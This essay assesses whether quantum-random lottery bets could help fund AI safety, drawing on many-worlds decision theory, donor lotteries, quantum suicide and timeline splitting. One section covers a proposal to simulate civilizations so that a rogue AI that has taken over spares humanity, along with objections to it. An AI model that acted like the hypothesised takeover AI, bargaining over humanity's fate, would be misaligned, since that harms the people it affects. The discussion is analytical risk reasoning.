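The main objection to Roko's scheme is that guaranteeing a winner in some branch doesn't make a quantum-random bet worth more than an ordinary bet at the same odds. If those odds are one in a million, the ordinary bet has only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a winner at all.

A gambler in a branching universe can work out what a bet is worth by multiplying the value of each outcome by its branch weight and adding up the results:

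value of the bet = Σ *wᵢ* × *Vᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of branch *i* and *Vᵢ* is how good things are in it. In a universe that doesn't branch, expected value has the same formula, with probabilities in place of weights. Each outcome's weight equals its probability, so the two bets always have the same value.

### Why go by weight?

Counting all branches equally would have absurd results. An altruist could double the value of the universe by measuring the spin of an atom, which would make two copies of everyone without changing anyone's life.

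The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace tried to prove that a rational agent who knows that an outcome has weight *p* must act as if it had probability *p* (summarized in Finkelstein 2009, *Has the Born rule been proven?*). Wallace derived this from axioms about rational preference. One axiom requires a person to prefer plan A to plan B now if at least one of their later selves would prefer A and no later self in any branch would prefer B. Another requires preferences to stay the same under very small changes to a bet, because nobody can know the weights with perfect precision.

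Finkelstein replied by describing people who ignore the weights and don't seem irrational. One is the Optimist, who judges a bet only by its largest prize because he expects to become the later self who gets it. In an invented example, he would swap a guaranteed $999 million for a one-in-a-million chance at $1 billion. He breaks Wallace's axiom about later selves. Suppose one later self can have either $2 or $1, while another gets $3 either way. The first wants the $2, but the Optimist doesn't care, since he expects to be the one with $3. Finkelstein thought this might be callous but saw nothing irrational in it.

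Another character, the Stoic, satisfies all of Wallace's axioms. He also expects the best possible outcome, and he reasons that every bet has some branch, of tiny weight, in which a freak quantum event gives him all the money in the universe. He therefore likes all bets equally. Wallace could add an axiom to exclude him, but Finkelstein objected that its only justification might be that the proof requires it.

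Finkelstein may well be right that rationality alone doesn't require anyone to follow the weights, but this doesn't rescue Roko's scheme. An altruist can hardly be as callous as the Optimist about branches full of people. The Stoic has no reason to buy a ticket, because he expects to get the money anyway. A commenter on *Lotteries & MWI* similarly thought there were probably already a few timelines in which he got drunk, walked into a store and bought a winning ticket. Buying one on purpose achieves something only if a branch with a weight of one in a million is worth more than one with a far smaller weight. Anyone who accepts that already cares about weight, and the natural way to do so is to value branches in proportion to their weight.

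### Betting compared with giving

In the earlier example, the chance of survival is 1% without a $1 billion donation and 60% with it. If the chance rises in proportion to the money, giving $1,000 directly and staking it on a fair bet that could turn it into $1 billion each raise the overall chance by 0.59 in a million. The gift adds a millionth of the 59 percentage points in every branch, while the bet adds all 59 points in branches that make up a millionth of the total weight.

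Other assumptions break the tie. These illustrative figures show how much each use of the $1,000 adds to the chance of survival, in millionths:

| How money affects survival | Given directly | Bet for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion, with a fair bet | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| In proportion, but the house keeps 40% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Only the full $1 billion helps | 0 | 0.59 |
| With the square root of the money, so early dollars do most | 590 | 0.59 |

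The bet beats a direct gift only when small sums are useless. Even then, the work depends on the total everyone gives, not the size of one gift. If the work needs some unknown total, equally likely to be anywhere up to $1 billion, a $1,000 gift has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the one that reaches it, so the gift is again as good as the bet.

*Lotteries & MWI* makes a personal version of the same argument. Its author imagined a million copies of himself in the path of a tornado, only one of whom had won a lottery and could afford a storm cellar. The other copies would have died anyway, so they lost little by buying a ticket. He added that a big enough prize could also pay for a Friendly AI, which is close to Roko's scheme, but he was mostly concerned with his own survival. Another commenter asked how anyone could be in so much danger that a lottery was their best hope, and suggested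 moving house.

A third commenter thought the exercise pointless because whenever you buy a ticket, another version of you doesn't. But if you firmly decide to buy, the branches where you do carry most of the weight, just as a loaded die favors some rolls without making the others impossible.

None of the figures in the table depends on many-worlds. An altruist who believes that only huge sums help has the same reason to buy an ordinary lottery ticket as a quantum one, so anyone who thinks buying the ordinary ticket is silly should think the same of the quantum one.

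Donor lotteries offer some of the advantages of a large sum without a casino. Donors pool money they already meant to give, and an ordinary random draw picks one of them to decide where it all goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. If a hundred donors contribute $1,000 each, the winner directs $100,000 and has a good reason to spend weeks choosing a charity. Unlike Roko's bettor, the donors give the full $100,000 to charity in every branch, but the pot can't grow beyond what they contribute.

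### Counting only the branches you live in

Leaving out branches changes the formula's answer. *Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012) describes a two-player version of quantum Russian roulette, in which strangers put equal sums into a pot and the survivor takes it. According to the post, players who expect to experience only winning are reasoning incorrectly, even if many-worlds is true.

The usual reply is that the dead player's friends would grieve. A LessWrong writer removed that complication with the Quantum Doomsday Lottery. One device buys lottery tickets using quantum-random numbers, and another puts you to sleep before the draw. If your ticket loses, a third device destroys the Earth, so nobody is left to grieve and you wake up only in branches where you have won. A person who counts only the branches they live in should be eager to play.

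Roko's bettor, holding the same ticket, would win in the same branches and be slightly poorer in the others, so destroying the Earth does not add any winners. Someone who thinks destroying it improves the bet is ignoring the branches where extinction happens, so they also have no reason to fund work to prevent extinction.

The plan also has a practical flaw, which is that the machine meant to kill the losers might fail. Suppose the ticket wins in one branch in two million, and the machine fails one time in a million, leaving the loser alive but crippled. There would be two crippled losers for every winner, so two-thirds of the survivors would be worse off than if they had never played.

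Wei Dai described a case in which leaving out the bad branches looks less crazy. A powerful being tells you that you live in a simulation and offers to turn it into your personal heaven. It can also make a billion copies of the simulation as it was, in which you live an ordinary life and die. Declining the copies isn't obviously crazy. But suppose the copies already exist, and the being will switch them off if you decline them. That looks much like quantum suicide. The example shows that intuitions about creating people and killing them are hard to reconcile when copies are involved. Still, most people distinguish declining to create people from killing them, and the Doomsday Lottery kills people who already exist.

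*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends a narrower view. The philosopher David Papineau pointed out that people reasonably care about things they will never experience, such as what happens to their garden after they die. The paper accepts this and leaves out the dead branches only when judging what a person's own future experience is worth. It argues that Deutsch and Wallace's proof can't settle whether leaving them out is allowed, because a person must decide which outcomes count before the proof can begin. That is a fair point about the proof, but it doesn't help Roko, because his donors want other people to survive, and for that purpose even this paper would count every branch.

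The paper also describes a future in which cheap fusion reactors turn out to have been destroying the world in almost every branch for over twenty years. The survivors see no sign of danger, gradually stop worrying and leave the reactors on. The paper treats their calm as a reason to prefer the view that they should expect to survive. But only survivors can get used to the reactors, so their calm is weak evidence about whether anyone should leave them running.

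### Making sure that some branches survive

A person could count every branch and still care especially that humanity survives in at least one. *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, posted in February 2022 and discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using quantum randomness to make major decisions, so that different branches run different risks. Suppose two branches each have a 50% chance of extinction. If the same danger threatens both, they survive or die together, and the chance that at least one survives is 50%. If the dangers are independent, that chance rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, although the average chance of survival across the branches is still 50%.

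Choosing the colour of a house this way wouldn't help, because the same asteroid or AI would threaten both branches. The proposal is to randomize decisions such as whether a large funder invests in OpenAI, or who wins a large donor lottery. It also describes hypothetical cryptocurrency lotteries that guarantee each player a win in some branch, which is very close to Roko's idea. But its main aim is variety between branches, rather than a rich donor in one of them. When people already know the best option, randomizing means that some branches will take a worse one.

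A commenter on the forum used an example to show that the plan spreads the risk across branches without reducing it. Suppose investing in AI research either raises the chance of catastrophe to 98% or lowers it to zero, and not investing does the opposite, but nobody knows which. The risk is 49% whatever anyone does. An ordinary coin toss might send every branch down the dangerous path, while a quantum one sends half the branches, by weight, down each. The commenter compared this to betting $50 on red and $50 on black instead of $100 on red. The quantum toss guarantees that many people survive, but it also makes it almost certain that many die. Someone who thinks humanity's survival in some branch is good in itself may also have to count its extinction in another as bad in itself.

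The same commenter thought one more split was astronomically unlikely to make the difference between some survivors and none, because there are already so many branches. Someone else noted that quantum noise affects how parents' DNA is shuffled, so different branches contain different people, and their histories should diverge within a few centuries anyway. Both comments now appear at the top of *Splitting the timeline*, under the words "No longer as excited". They also count against Roko's bet if its purpose is to ensure that someone survives somewhere.

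*Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines* applies the idea to private donations. A donor who would otherwise divide money among several AI safety groups uses a quantum random number to pick one to receive it all. Like Roko's scheme, this lets an ordinary donor give each group more in some branches by giving it nothing in others, but no branch loses its donation to a casino. The plan makes sense for someone who thinks a second good future adds less than the first. One reader agreed that it would work as described but didn't consider the result an improvement.

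Branching could raise the expected value itself only if the branches could help each other. *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* describes ten identical universes, each with a copy of you tied to a trolley track. Button A has a 10% chance of stopping all ten trolleys, while button B uses quantum randomness to stop exactly one. Both save one life on average. But if the survivor is a surgeon who can travel between universes and revive the other nine, button B saves all ten. If such travel is possible with probability *p*, button B saves 1 + 9*p* lives on average. In the many-worlds interpretation, branches don't interact, so *p* is presumably tiny. A commenter added that if travel were possible, self-copying machines from other universes should have overrun this one by now.

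### Could the survivors pay for everyone else?

People in one branch might still influence an AI in another if the AI could predict what they would do. Matolcsi revived this idea, which he traced to Rolf Nelson, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He proposed that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it should simulate many civilizations that are about to build AI. An AI that takes over in a simulation and spares the people there would get ten real planets. One that harms them would get, at best, a server to run on. As in Nelson's plan, a real rogue AI may then leave Earth to humanity for a chance at ten planets. With these payoffs, an AI that cares only about planets should accept if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above 1 in 11.

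Nate Soares of MIRI, as SIAI is now called, had argued that decision theory would not save humanity from a rogue AI. He distinguished the probability that humanity survives from the share of branches in which it survives. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance without believing that it survives in 20% of branches, because the outcome may already be much the same in all of them, like a lottery number that is unknown but locked in a safe. If survival would take 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the surviving branches have about 1/2⁷⁵ of the weight. Soares estimated that even if the survivors traded everything they had, they would struggle to get a single star for humanity in the other branches.

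He also doubted that the survivors would know which of many possible AIs to compensate, or would want to spend their resources this way. Matolcsi answered that they could see which AIs arose in the simulations. He promised to contribute himself and thought some others would too, which is plausible, since they would give up only a tiny part of what they owned.

The argument about the 75 coincidences continued in the comments. Matolcsi pointed out that quantum chance had determined whether Soares was conceived. If Soares's work reduced the risk by even one in ten billion, a little quantum luck a few decades ago had changed the odds by far more than 1 in 2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they began fifty years ago. But the survivors would then be different people, with many other doomed populations to care about and no reliable way to tell which of them had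 really existed. So survivors may well exist, but it is much less clear that they would give up resources to save this particular world.

Roko's winners would mainly pay for research in their own branch, but he may also have had something like the 2024 plan in mind. In second-hand accounts, RationalWiki mentions a trade with unfriendly AIs, and a podcast description from Attitude Consultant says the winnings would secure "rescue simulations" for the donors.

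If such trades worked, a quantum bet could beat a classical one, because the winning branch could help the losing ones. Roko's bettor needs only about twenty even-odds coincidences to become a billionaire, compared with 75 for the survivors Soares described, so the winners' branches would have far more to offer. But this advantage matters only if almost no branch would survive without the bet. If 1% of the branch weight survives anyway, those survivors outweigh the ones the bet adds by about 17,000 to one, and they could trade with the AIs without Roko's help.

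### Quantum immortality and AI risk

Turchin and Miller (2025) ask how someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, but is sure of surviving in some branch, should explain that survival. In a version for the Effective Altruism Forum, Miller and Turchin give a simpler puzzle. You guess the tenth digit of pi and go to sleep while seven quantum coins are tossed. You die unless your guess is right or all seven coins land heads. The guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. By Bayes' rule, about 93% of survivors guessed correctly. So if you are certain to survive, it seems you can be 93% sure of your random guess before you go to sleep.

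That can't be right, because the digit is the same in every branch and only the coins vary. Being wrong about the danger from AI is like the digit, since it would be the same in every branch, whereas a lucky escape would happen only in some, like a particular result of the coin tosses. Miller and Turchin suggest giving up on such probabilities, accepting the strange result, or supposing that future survival is already reflected in events that make it more likely. Their example is a growing risk of war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of AI chips. They admit they haven't proved this, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence, since almost any setback for AI would seem to fit.

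They also discuss investment. If AI becomes very powerful and humanity survives through luck, shares in a company like Microsoft should do extremely well, and the investor will be alive to benefit. Like Roko, they connect a financial decision to the branches where humanity survives, but his money was supposed to create more of those branches, while theirs only makes the investor richer in them. This reasoning doesn't require quantum immortality, because even in a single world investors can use their money only if they survive.
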